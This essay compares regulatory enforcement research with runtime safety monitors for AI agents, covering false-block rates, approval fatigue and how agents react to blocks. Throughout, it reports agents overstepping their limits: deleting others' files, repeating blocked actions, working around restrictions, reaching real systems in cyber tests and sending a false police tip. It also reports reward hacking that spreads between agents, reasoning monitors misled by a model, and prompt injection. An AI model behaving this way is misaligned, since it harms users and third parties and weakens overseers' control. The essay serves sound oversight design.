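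An agent trying to free disk space might try to delete `render_cache`, a directory that holds a colleague's files and has no backup. The monitor should block this first attempt because the loss would be permanent, but it shouldn't give it the highest severity, since the agent has probably mistaken the directory for a cache and can still free space elsewhere. If the agent then tries to empty the same directory with `find -delete`, after the monitor has explained that the files belong to a colleague, the second attempt is much more worrying than an unrelated block would be. The monitor should then hold the run for a person instead of waiting for a third attempt.

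## What too much intervention costs

Over-enforcement means intervening more often or more severely than the prevented harm justifies. If a monitor escalates after one false block, the whole task can be lost. Regulators also over-enforce, and research on them describes losses that counting false positives would leave out, because people change their behavior after an intervention.

### Rules that ignore circumstances

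The classic account is Bardach and Kagan's *Going by the Book* (1982), which draws on extensive interviews. They use "regulatory unreasonableness" to mean enforcing a rule where compliance would achieve little or cost far more than it is worth. For example, an inspector might fine a factory because the railing on an unused platform is two inches too low. A higher railing would protect nobody, but the rule has no exception and the inspector doesn't make one.

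The manager pays for the railing and resents it. He may then stop telling the inspector about real hazards and do only what the written rules require. Those rules never cover every hazard, so the factory can become more dangerous even as violations fall. Bardach and Kagan conclude that regulators do better when they apply rules flexibly. Interviews can show how resentment leads to minimal cooperation, but not how often.

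A penalty can even increase the behavior it targets. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind whenever parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. Six randomly chosen centers then began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) for pickups ten or more minutes late, and dropped the fine 12 weeks later. The table gives the average number of late pickups per center per week.

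| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled, and they stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents new information. The contract hadn't specified what would happen to a parent who was often late, so parents might have feared something serious, such as losing their place. After the fine was introduced, they had reason to think the worst outcome was a charge smaller than a babysitter's hourly wage. Another possibility is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and stopped feeling guilty once they were paying for it.

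The same researchers repeated the study and tracked each family. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) reports that lateness again rose with the fine and didn't fall when the centers removed it. The increase was larger among families that had often been late before.

Fines for lateness don't always backfire. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes a fine that the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced at its 32 after-school centers in 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had planned the fine with parents and justified it by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The charge rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort, so parents couldn't assume a small payment was the worst that could happen. The comparison covers two years in one town, and something else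 may explain part of the fall.

### When over-compliance is a benefit

Enforcement can also lead firms to do more than the law requires, which economists call over-compliance. *Enforcement and over-compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2008) analyzed monthly records from 251 American pulp and paper mills between 1990 and 2004. The average mill released less than 40% of the pollution its permit allowed, and only about 1% of mills broke their limits in a typical month.

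Total discharges in a state fell by about 7% in the year after regulators there fined a mill. Most of the reduction came from mills that were already below their limits, including mills that regulators hadn't fined. State agencies issued only 39 such fines in the whole period, and the median fine was $9,000.

Mills below the limit had reason to react because their discharges varied. The mills treat wastewater with microorganisms that are sensitive to temperature and acidity, so a bad month can push a normally clean mill over its limit. About half of the violations for oxygen-consuming pollution came from mills that typically discharged less than half their limit. Treatment that reduces one pollutant also tends to reduce others, so a mill trying to meet one limit may end up far below another.

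Whether the extra reduction is a benefit depends on how strict the legal limit is. Pollution below the limit still does harm, so removing another ton is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose the next ton would do $150 of damage. If a mill can remove it for $100, society gains $50. If the limit is already so strict that removing the next ton costs $400, society loses $250. Shimshack and Ward similarly expect a gain only if the standards aren't too tight.

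An agent can also over-comply. Suppose a monitor blocks the deletion of `/data/shared/render_cache`, and from then on the agent copies every directory to another machine before deleting it. The copy is worth making if a directory holds someone's only results, but not if it holds temporary files the agent created a minute ago. If the agent stops deleting anything at all, the disk stays full and nobody is safer. Giving up a harmless action prevents no harm, unlike a mill's cuts to pollution that the law allows.

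### Why most blocks can be wrong

Most of a monitor's blocks can be wrong even when its error rates are low, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor blocks 83% of harmful actions and 0.4% of acceptable ones, the rates Anthropic measured for auto mode. Out of 100,000 actions, it would block 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 400 of the 99,900 acceptable ones, so only about 17% of its blocks would be right.

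If b is the share of actions that are harmful (the base rate), c is the share of harmful actions that the monitor blocks, and f is the share of harmless actions that it blocks (the false-positive rate), then the share of blocks that are correct is bc/(bc + (1 − b)f).

| Base rate | Right blocks per 100,000 actions | False blocks per 100,000 actions | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
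| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

Catching more harmful actions barely increases the share of blocks that are correct. If one in 1,000 actions is harmful and the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, catching every harmful action would raise that share only from 17% to 20%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.08% would raise it to about half. The base rate of harmful actions matters most, and it varies between workplaces, so the same monitor's blocks may be usually right in a company under attack and nearly always wrong in one that isn't.

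A monitor with a low share of correct blocks isn't necessarily over-enforcing. At 17%, it makes about 4.8 false blocks for each correct one. If each false block wastes 10 minutes, the monitor is worth having when the average harmful action it stops would have done more than 48 minutes of damage. Deleting the only copy of a colleague's work, which would take her about 1,000 minutes to redo, easily meets this test, but deleting files she could restore from a backup in 20 minutes doesn't.

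### What monitors block by mistake

False blocks follow patterns. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check each tool call before it runs, then sorted its mistakes by hand. Their training data paired harmful runs with safe ones that were identical up to the risky step, so that the model would have to judge the action and not just the setting. The data also included harmless runs that used the same tools.

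StepGuard made 575 errors on five collections of recorded agent behavior, and 307 of them were false positives. The examples in the table are invented.

| Cause of the false positive | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 43.6% | The agent deletes a temporary file that it created |
| Suspicious material that the agent handled safely | 25.7% | The agent reads a page with planted instructions and ignores them |
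| Poor work mistaken for danger | 20.8% | The agent lists the same directory three times |
| Authorized action involving an outside party | 3.3% | The agent emails a report to a client, as the user asked |
| Broad but authorized request | 1.6% | The user asks the agent to empty a whole scratch disk |
| Other | 4.9% | |

The model often reacted to a powerful tool or a suspicious text instead of to what the agent did, even after training designed to prevent this. Harmful cases are much more common in these collections than in ordinary work, and false positives in ordinary work may have a different mix of causes. For instance, an office where agents rarely encounter planted instructions would have few false positives of the kind in the second row.

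Developers can reduce false positives without letting many more attacks through. After its first stage of training, StepGuard correctly classified 91.1% of unsafe examples but only 69.3% of safe ones. In the second stage, Zheng and colleagues gave more weight to whichever kind it got wrong more often. On AgentDojo, a guarded agent then completed 90.7% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 85.3% when they used a standard method for that stage. On AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks, it completed 66.7% instead of 60.0%. The share of attacks that succeeded rose by only 0.3 percentage points on each.

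### Safety gains and lost work

Agents can also give up good work when a system only instructs them and never blocks anything. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) derives 15 rules from 461 recorded failures of coding agents. Each rule describes when it applies, what to avoid, what to do instead and any exceptions. One tells the agent not to weaken a failing test unless the task is to change the test. The agent loads the rules relevant to its current instruction but can ignore them.

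Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 other programming tasks, using Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Each task had several legitimate steps and one trap, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. The agent attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without them. Three reviewers judged how the rules had affected each of the 300 runs that used them.

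| Effect of the rules | Runs |
|---|---|
| Prevented bad behavior, with no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Prevented bad behavior, but some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Only lost legitimate work | 25 |
| Only caused bad behavior | 6 |
| Caused bad behavior and lost legitimate work | 1 |

The rules improved safety in 129 runs, and the agent lost legitimate work in 55. It refused or skipped work that it could safely have done in 19.3% of runs with the rules and in none without them. It completed all the legitimate work in 42% of runs with the rules, down from 49% without them, though that difference could be due to chance. Still, the share of runs that succeeded in every respect rose from 21.7% to 35.0%, so the rules were clearly worth having for these tasks.

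The balance between harm prevented and work lost could be different in ordinary use. Every test task contained a trap, so the rules had a chance to help each time. If only one task in 100 contained one, the rules would prevent far less harm. The study can't show how much work would still go unfinished because of the rules, since some agents may have abandoned the rest of a task only after running into the trap. The reviewers could also tell which runs used the rules, and this may have influenced their judgments.

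### Approval fatigue

A monitor that asks a person to approve too many actions uses up their attention. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and reports that people stop paying close attention after approving many of them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The 93% alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because if only one action in 1,000 were harmful, a perfectly careful user could accept 99.9% of prompts. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which is better evidence of fatigue.

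Some users switch the checks off. Claude Code has a setting for this called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. A strict monitor can therefore protect people less than a lenient one. If a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions but one user in five turns it off, it stops 72% of them, assuming all users face similar risks. A monitor that catches 75% stops more if everyone leaves it on.

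Anthropic built auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise skip the checks. For them, even a monitor that misses some harmful actions is a large improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be worse for someone who carefully reads every command, and advises against using it in place of careful review on critical systems.

Anthropic's customers describe similar pressures in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated approving every command, but the company considered skipping approval too dangerous. One engineer began building his own monitor, which approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. He shelved it when auto mode came out. An engineer at the software company Gusto uses auto mode for most work, but checks each call by hand when an agent is changing live infrastructure.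 Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so their satisfaction isn't evidence of how users generally feel. Anthropic also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) that its monitor blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. At some business customers, roughly 40% of actions had previously been stopped. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 4% excludes actions that run without review, which are the large majority, and the 7% counts chats instead of actions.

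Cursor doesn't report how many of its blocks are correct. For half to be correct, at least 2% of the reviewed actions would have to be harmful. That is possible, since most routine commands never reach the monitor, but it would be a high rate for ordinary programming.

Gomes and McPeak also ran the same test cases repeatedly to find ones where the monitor's decision varied. If it allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, they took this as a sign that its instructions were unclear. An inconsistent monitor is especially tiring for users because they can't learn what it will allow.

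### Whether a false block costs only a retry

Anthropic says that each false block "costs a single retry". If this is right, over-enforcement is a minor problem for monitors that let the agent continue. If a retry takes one minute, the 4.8 false blocks for each correct one waste less than five minutes. The monitor is then worth having even on the server with a backup, where a harmful deletion does only 20 minutes of damage.

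The answer depends on whether the agent recovers after a block, and tests of StepGuard suggest that recovery varies greatly with the task. When StepGuard blocked a call, the agent received a prompt to reconsider and could try again. The table shows the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed.

| Test | No guard | StepGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 73.3% | 66.7% |
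| AgentHarm | 70.9% | 52.8% |

With StepGuard, the agent completed as many tasks on AgentDojo as before, which supports Anthropic's answer. On AgentHarm, where harmless and harmful tasks closely resemble each other, it completed about a quarter fewer. Another guard, ShieldAgent, reduced completion on AgentHarm to 18.7%. Agents in auto mode may recover more often, because auto mode gives them a reason for the block and the message in the StepGuard test didn't.

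Even if agents rarely abandon a task after a false block, the abandoned tasks can waste more time than all the retries. Suppose 95% of false blocks lead to a one-minute retry, and in the other 5% the agent abandons the task and an hour is lost. The average false block then wastes about four minutes, three of them from abandoned tasks. The 4.8 false blocks for each right one therefore waste about 19 minutes, which makes the monitor barely worth having on the server with a backup.

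A retry can also succeed too late, as in the prescribing-alert trial, where some patients waited days for a drug they needed. Checking takes time even when every verdict is right. StepGuard adds about 0.6 seconds per call, or 7% of the total time on AgentDojo, and some gates multiply the agent's token use.

Developers can measure most of these losses by running the same harmless tasks with the monitor on and off, then comparing how many the agent finishes and how long they take. The comparison also includes the effect of useful steps that the agent skips because of an earlier refusal, which don't appear in a log of blocks.

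## Which findings about firms hold for AI agents

Responsive regulation assumes that a firm remembers how the regulator treated it, wants to avoid penalties, repays good treatment and resents unfair treatment. Firms behave this way because people run them. An AI agent may share only some of these traits, so a developer can't adopt the theory's advice wholesale.

### Preventing without deterring

The biggest difference is that a monitor can check an agent's calls before they run, while a regulator usually inspects a few acts after they have happened and relies on firms' fear of getting caught. The EPA, for example, could inspect fewer than 0.5% of renovators a year. If a contractor saves $1,000 by breaking a rule and has a 0.5% chance of being inspected, the fine must exceed $200,000 to make the violation unprofitable. If a monitor blocks 83% of harmful calls, it does so even when the agent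 has no fear of punishment.

The contrast isn't complete, because some of an agent's calls skip the monitor and some regulators act in advance. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the rules for machines such as self-driving vehicles tend to require testing and certification before use. They also argue that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective at managing risk once AI systems act on their own.

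A drawback of acting in advance is that the monitor has to predict harm. An inspector who finds a polluted river knows that something went wrong, but when a monitor blocks a deletion, it may never become clear whether anyone needed the files.

Persuasion is still useful to a monitor because an agent can try again after a block. Auto mode misses 17% of harmful deletions, so an agent that tries three times would get one through 43% of the time, if the misses are independent. Lowering the miss rate to 10% would reduce that 43% to 27%. An explanation that stopped agents from retrying would reduce it to 17%, and so would prevent more harm here than the lower miss rate would.

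### What an agent remembers

A firm's managers remember last year's fine. Most agents have only the text of the current run and any notes from earlier ones.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how far reward hacking spreads. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade getting around the tests and told the agent to report any task it couldn't complete as specified. In some conditions, the agent could also read its teammates' code, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted each submission.

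In one experiment, agents solved a first problem and then a second one in the same conversation, with an empty record for the second. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a gap that could be due to chance.

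The history of a run can therefore affect an agent strongly during the run and hardly at all afterwards. A regulator can't erase a firm's memory, but a developer can end a run that has gone wrong and give the notes to a new agent. However, the agents in the experiment had seen cheating succeed, and nobody has tested whether the memory of a block fades in the same way.

### What a sanction takes away

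An agent has no money or license to lose. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adapts human sanctions into three kinds for AI: penalties on an agent's reward or score, restrictions on what it can do, and exclusion from the network where it deals with other agents. A lower score changes an agent's behavior only if the agent is still learning from it. Restriction and exclusion work even when penalties don't change the agent's behavior, much as revoking a license stops a firm that fines can't deter.

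*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reports an experiment with simulated merchants in which an AI merchant was instructed to exploit the market's tolerance for a few complaints. It did so clumsily, making far more false claims than the tolerance allowed. A rule that lowered its reputation with every excess complaint kept the harm to consumers between 0.24 and 0.35 on the study's scale, while a rule that acted only when complaints crossed a threshold allowed 0.52 to 0.71. The merchant kept making false claims under the first rule, so much of the protection probably came from the merchant reaching fewer customers.

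Written threats can still affect an agent, but they sometimes reduce compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), 12 models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental rule required them to use certified vendors, the cheapest of which charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule without a penalty, ten models complied every time. When the prompt also stated that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B and from 83% to 62% for GLM 4.7 Flash. Four others fell by 4 to 12 percentage points. The remaining five stayed at 100%, although the paper's text describes a substantial reduction across all the models.

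This resembles what happened at the day-care centers where a small fine doubled late pickups. But the added sentence gave both the size of the fine and the weakness of enforcement, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The company, not the model, would have paid the fine, so an agent can apparently weigh penalties on its user's behalf even when it wouldn't bear them itself.

Deterrence theory describes some models much better than others. In one condition, the models read that the choice of vendor was optional but that a fine of $7,200 was likely, three times the extra cost of a certified vendor. Four models always chose a certified vendor, while Gemini 3 Flash did so only 18% of the time.

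A monitor's warning should probably state that an action is forbidden and why, but leave out how much the action counts against the agent. A message such as "this adds one point to your risk score, and the limit is 20" might lead an agent to treat the first 19 points as an allowance. No one has published a test of this with a monitor's warnings.

### Goodwill and resentment

Tit-for-tat works on firms that adjust to how others treat them. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared models with people in a ten-round game. In each round, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays every player 0.4 tokens, so contributing one costs the giver 0.6 overall and earns the group 1.6. People typically start by giving about half their tokens and give less as the game goes on. The models' contributions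 stayed flat or rose, regardless of model size.

In a version where players could pay to punish one another, punishment slightly lowered the models' contributions, whereas it raises people's. The models also hardly ever retaliated. They seemed to settle on a level of cooperation at the start and keep to it. If agents at work behave this way, a monitor will neither make them more cooperative by being lenient nor provoke retaliation by being strict. But Teo used Qwen 2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters, and current agents are far more capable and may adjust more to how they are treated.

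Greater reasoning ability doesn't guarantee more cooperation. *PAVE* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment in which agents chose between a group that punished free riders and one that didn't. GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while models trained to reason chose the group without punishment and exploited the others.

There is less evidence on resentment, and the closest test concerns a rule's authority. Okamoto and colleagues replaced "requires" with a neutral statement that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases. With no fine mentioned, compliance ranged from 19% for GLM 4.7 Flash to 100% for Qwen 3.5 Flash. Some models seem to follow a rule only when it is worded as a command, which is different from a manager obeying less because an inspector was rude to him.

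The people around the agent do resent unfair enforcement, like the engineers who hated approving every command. A developer who wants to preserve goodwill should therefore focus on the users, who can switch the monitor off. The monitor should still start gently with the agent, because a warning or an explained block gives the agent information and lets it finish the task.

### When agents see another agent's violation

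Punishing one firm can improve the behavior of others. For example, after regulators fined a paper mill, mills they hadn't fined also cut their pollution. Among agents, seeing a violation can worsen behavior more than its rejection improves it. Vaid varied what agents learned about a teammate's cheating. The figures below are for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and come from separate experiments.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
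|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| A cheat that the automatic check had accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, plus a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The AI reviewer detected cheats well, approving only one of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. In experiments that used automatic labels, most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

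Vaid offers two explanations. One is that agents treat acceptance as permission. They often cited it in their reasoning, and 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when given a single sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without it. The other is that the record showed agents a way to pass the faulty test, which every honest solution failed. This would explain why a rejected cheat still spread. Seeing teammates fail also had some effect on its own. Of the agents that saw six honest teammates fail, 14% cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record.

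A log that other agents can read may therefore spread the actions that a monitor blocks. A developer could let only people read the details of blocked calls, though the experiments didn't test whether removing rejected work from the record would help.

Warnings between agents worked better, if they came early. In one experiment, the record contained an unlabeled cheat. A chat message from an honest teammate naming the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. In another experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the check had already accepted it. A note in the record made almost no difference. These results support persuading agents before a violation succeeds, and they suggest sending a warning directly to the agent instead of leaving it in a file.

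Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so agents may respond differently to a blocked deletion or email. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

### Three kinds of violator and four causes of dangerous actions

Regulators try to match their response to the reason for a violation. In *The "Criminology of the Corporation" and Regulatory Enforcement Strategies* (1984), Robert Kagan and John Scholz distinguished three kinds of violator. Calculating firms break the law when it pays, and penalties can deter them. Principled firms usually obey but resist rules they consider unreasonable, so the regulator should persuade them and sometimes compromise. Incompetent firms break rules through bad management or ignorance, and need advice.

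Anthropic designed auto mode around four causes of dangerous actions. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. Injected instructions in a file or web page can redirect an agent toward an attacker's goal. A misaligned agent pursues a goal of its own. Any of these could lead an agent to run the same command on the shared server.

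| Cause | Why the agent deletes `render_cache` | Closest kind of firm | What to do after blocking the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | It knows that colleagues use the directory, but it wants to free 200 gigabytes | Calculating, in part | Tell it what the user authorized, and let it ask for more |
| Honest mistake | It thinks programs can regenerate the files | Incompetent | Give it the missing fact or a safer command |
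| Injected instructions | A text file tells it to delete the directory | None | Warn it about the file, and end the run if it keeps obeying |
| Misalignment | It wants to remove evidence of an earlier error | Principled or calculating, depending on its motive | End the run and alert a person |

Anthropic's answer in all four cases is to block the action, because a deletion does the same damage whatever the motive. The cause matters more for deciding what to do afterward, and in mild cases where a warning might be enough.

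The theory applies best to honest mistakes. Advice can work faster on an agent than on a firm, since one sentence about who changed the files may be enough to correct it. But no warning will fix an underlying model that is too weak for the task, just as advice can't turn an unqualified manager into a nuclear engineer. The operator then has to use a better model or give the agent less to do.

An overeager agent resembles a calculating firm because it breaks a rule to get a result. But it keeps none of the profit, so a larger penalty takes nothing from it. Telling the agent what it is permitted to do may work better, depending on the model. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of incidents in which its models had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. When researchers replayed the situation with clues that the model lacked authorization, Claude Opus 4.7 went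 ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued when they made it clearer that the harm could be real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

None of the three kinds of firm is a good match for an agent that follows injected instructions. The closest comparison is a company whose employee obeys a fraudster's forged letter. Penalties make no sense here, and persuasion by the monitor is risky because an attacker has already persuaded the agent.

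The principled violator may resemble what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, where a model acts on its own motives against the user's instructions, for example to protect another model. A regulator can compromise with a principled firm, which has a legal right to argue that a rule is unreasonable, but a monitor shouldn't let a harmful action run just because the agent objects to the rule. The objection may still be correct, so a person should be able to read it and change the rule.

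The categories also overlap. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said it didn't see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. In its September analysis, it again found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, but it classed two behaviors as misalignment: recklessness, and a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. Recklessness in pursuit of a task is very close to what Anthropic had earlier called overeagerness.

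An incident with the Philadelphia police is just as hard to classify. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out forms in general. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it sent the police an invented tip, which their system flagged as spam. This could be an honest mistake about the form's purpose or an overeager reading of a badly specified task.

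A monitor therefore can't rely on identifying the cause first, and the agent's own account may be misleading. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. What the agent does after the monitor blocks an action and explains why is often better evidence. If the agent checks who owns the files, it probably made a mistake. If it keeps trying to empty the same directory, the monitor should assume something worse than a mistake, even if it can't identify the cause.

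### How agents react to restrictions

In most of the cases that Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The cases include getting around limits in a tool and reaching data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Because the report collects unintended actions, we can't tell from it how often Claude respects a restriction. In the small sample from OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, the agent took a safer route or asked the user after each of the seven denials.

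An agent may also fail to report that something stopped it, so the monitor itself should tell the user about important blocks. Otherwise, the user might believe the agent freed the disk space when it only tried to.

Okamoto and colleagues examined more than 6,000 rule violations by AI agents and found that the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of them. The share with no mention ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% depending on the model, and two of the most compliant models had the highest rates. A company that chose its agent only by how rarely it broke rules might therefore get one whose violations are harder to find in the logs.

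### Effects through training

Blocking an action during a run leaves the model itself unchanged, but enforcement can have lasting effects if the developer uses its results as a reward in training.

*AgentLTL* tested this by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 artificial tasks. Half the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from getting the right answer and a quarter from how closely the agent's steps matched a reference solution. The table shows how the model did on tasks outside the training set, before and after training.

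| Test | Compliance: before / after | Correct answers: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| 39 tasks with unfamiliar procedures | 62.8 / 80.3 | 7.7% / 46.2% |
| 39 tasks with unfamiliar tool names | 64.7 / 77.2 | 23.1% / 61.5% |
| Full benchmark of 360 tasks | 56.2 / 77.5 | 13.4% / 57.2% |

On the full benchmark, the trained model also made fewer tool calls, averaging 9.1 per task instead of 50.5. Compliance and accuracy improved together, but the reward included correct answers and reference solutions, so the gains can't all be credited to the compliance score. The study used one small model and arithmetic tools, and after training the model still got no correct answers on the hardest type of task.

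Anthropic found some evidence that adding more alignment training made larger models less likely to interpret evidence in a biased way on a test kept out of training. This may explain part of the improvement in its newest models, though Anthropic didn't find a single root cause for the problem.

A developer shouldn't penalize every action that a monitor has blocked. When harmful actions are rare, most blocks are wrong, so most of the penalties would teach the model to avoid acceptable work. A person or a more careful model would have to review the blocks first. Training against a monitor can also teach a model to hide bad behavior instead of giving it up.

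### Whether escalation should address the developer

Unlike the agent, the company that develops a model remembers past incidents, loses customers and money when the model causes harm, and can change the next version. Responsive regulation may therefore apply better to the developer than to the agent. The agent's violations would then be evidence of how well the developer is doing its job.

The developer isn't always at fault. Reed and colleagues describe a chain in which a developer trains the model, a deployer adapts it for a particular use, and a user gives it a task. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, and users who know the task may be unaware of those weaknesses. Reed and colleagues argue that a regulated business using the AI should remain primarily responsible, but that suppliers should share the responsibility according to their contribution,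 knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft, itself a supplier, funded the research, though the proposal would subject suppliers to more regulation.

On the shared server, the user wrote a vague request, the administrator gave the agent permission to delete other people's files, and the developer trained a model that assumes a directory is a cache because of its name. The pattern of violations can suggest whom to approach. If the same model makes this mistake at many organizations, the developer should fix it. If it happens only on this server, the administrator can solve most of the problem by restricting permissions. If only one person's agents do it, that person may need to write clearer instructions.

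A customer can escalate against a developer much as a regulator would against a firm. It can report the deletions and ask for a correction, then limit the model to reading files, and finally switch models. Switching can make a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always cheated. In the purchasing study, overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models. But which model does better can depend on the task. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a customer should test models on its own work.

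Escalation against a developer is too slow to protect files that are at risk now, and a single customer may have little influence over a large company. Developers can also act before anyone forces them to. After the false tip to the police, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. This changed the conditions for every agent, and none of them had to learn from the incident.

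A developer that investigates its own models may judge them too kindly. In July 2026, Anthropic described three of the cybersecurity incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to believe its targets were part of a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model said it believed. It has since agreed to let METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigate independently, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR's role is similar to the one Ayres and Braithwaite wanted outside groups to play in overseeing regulators.
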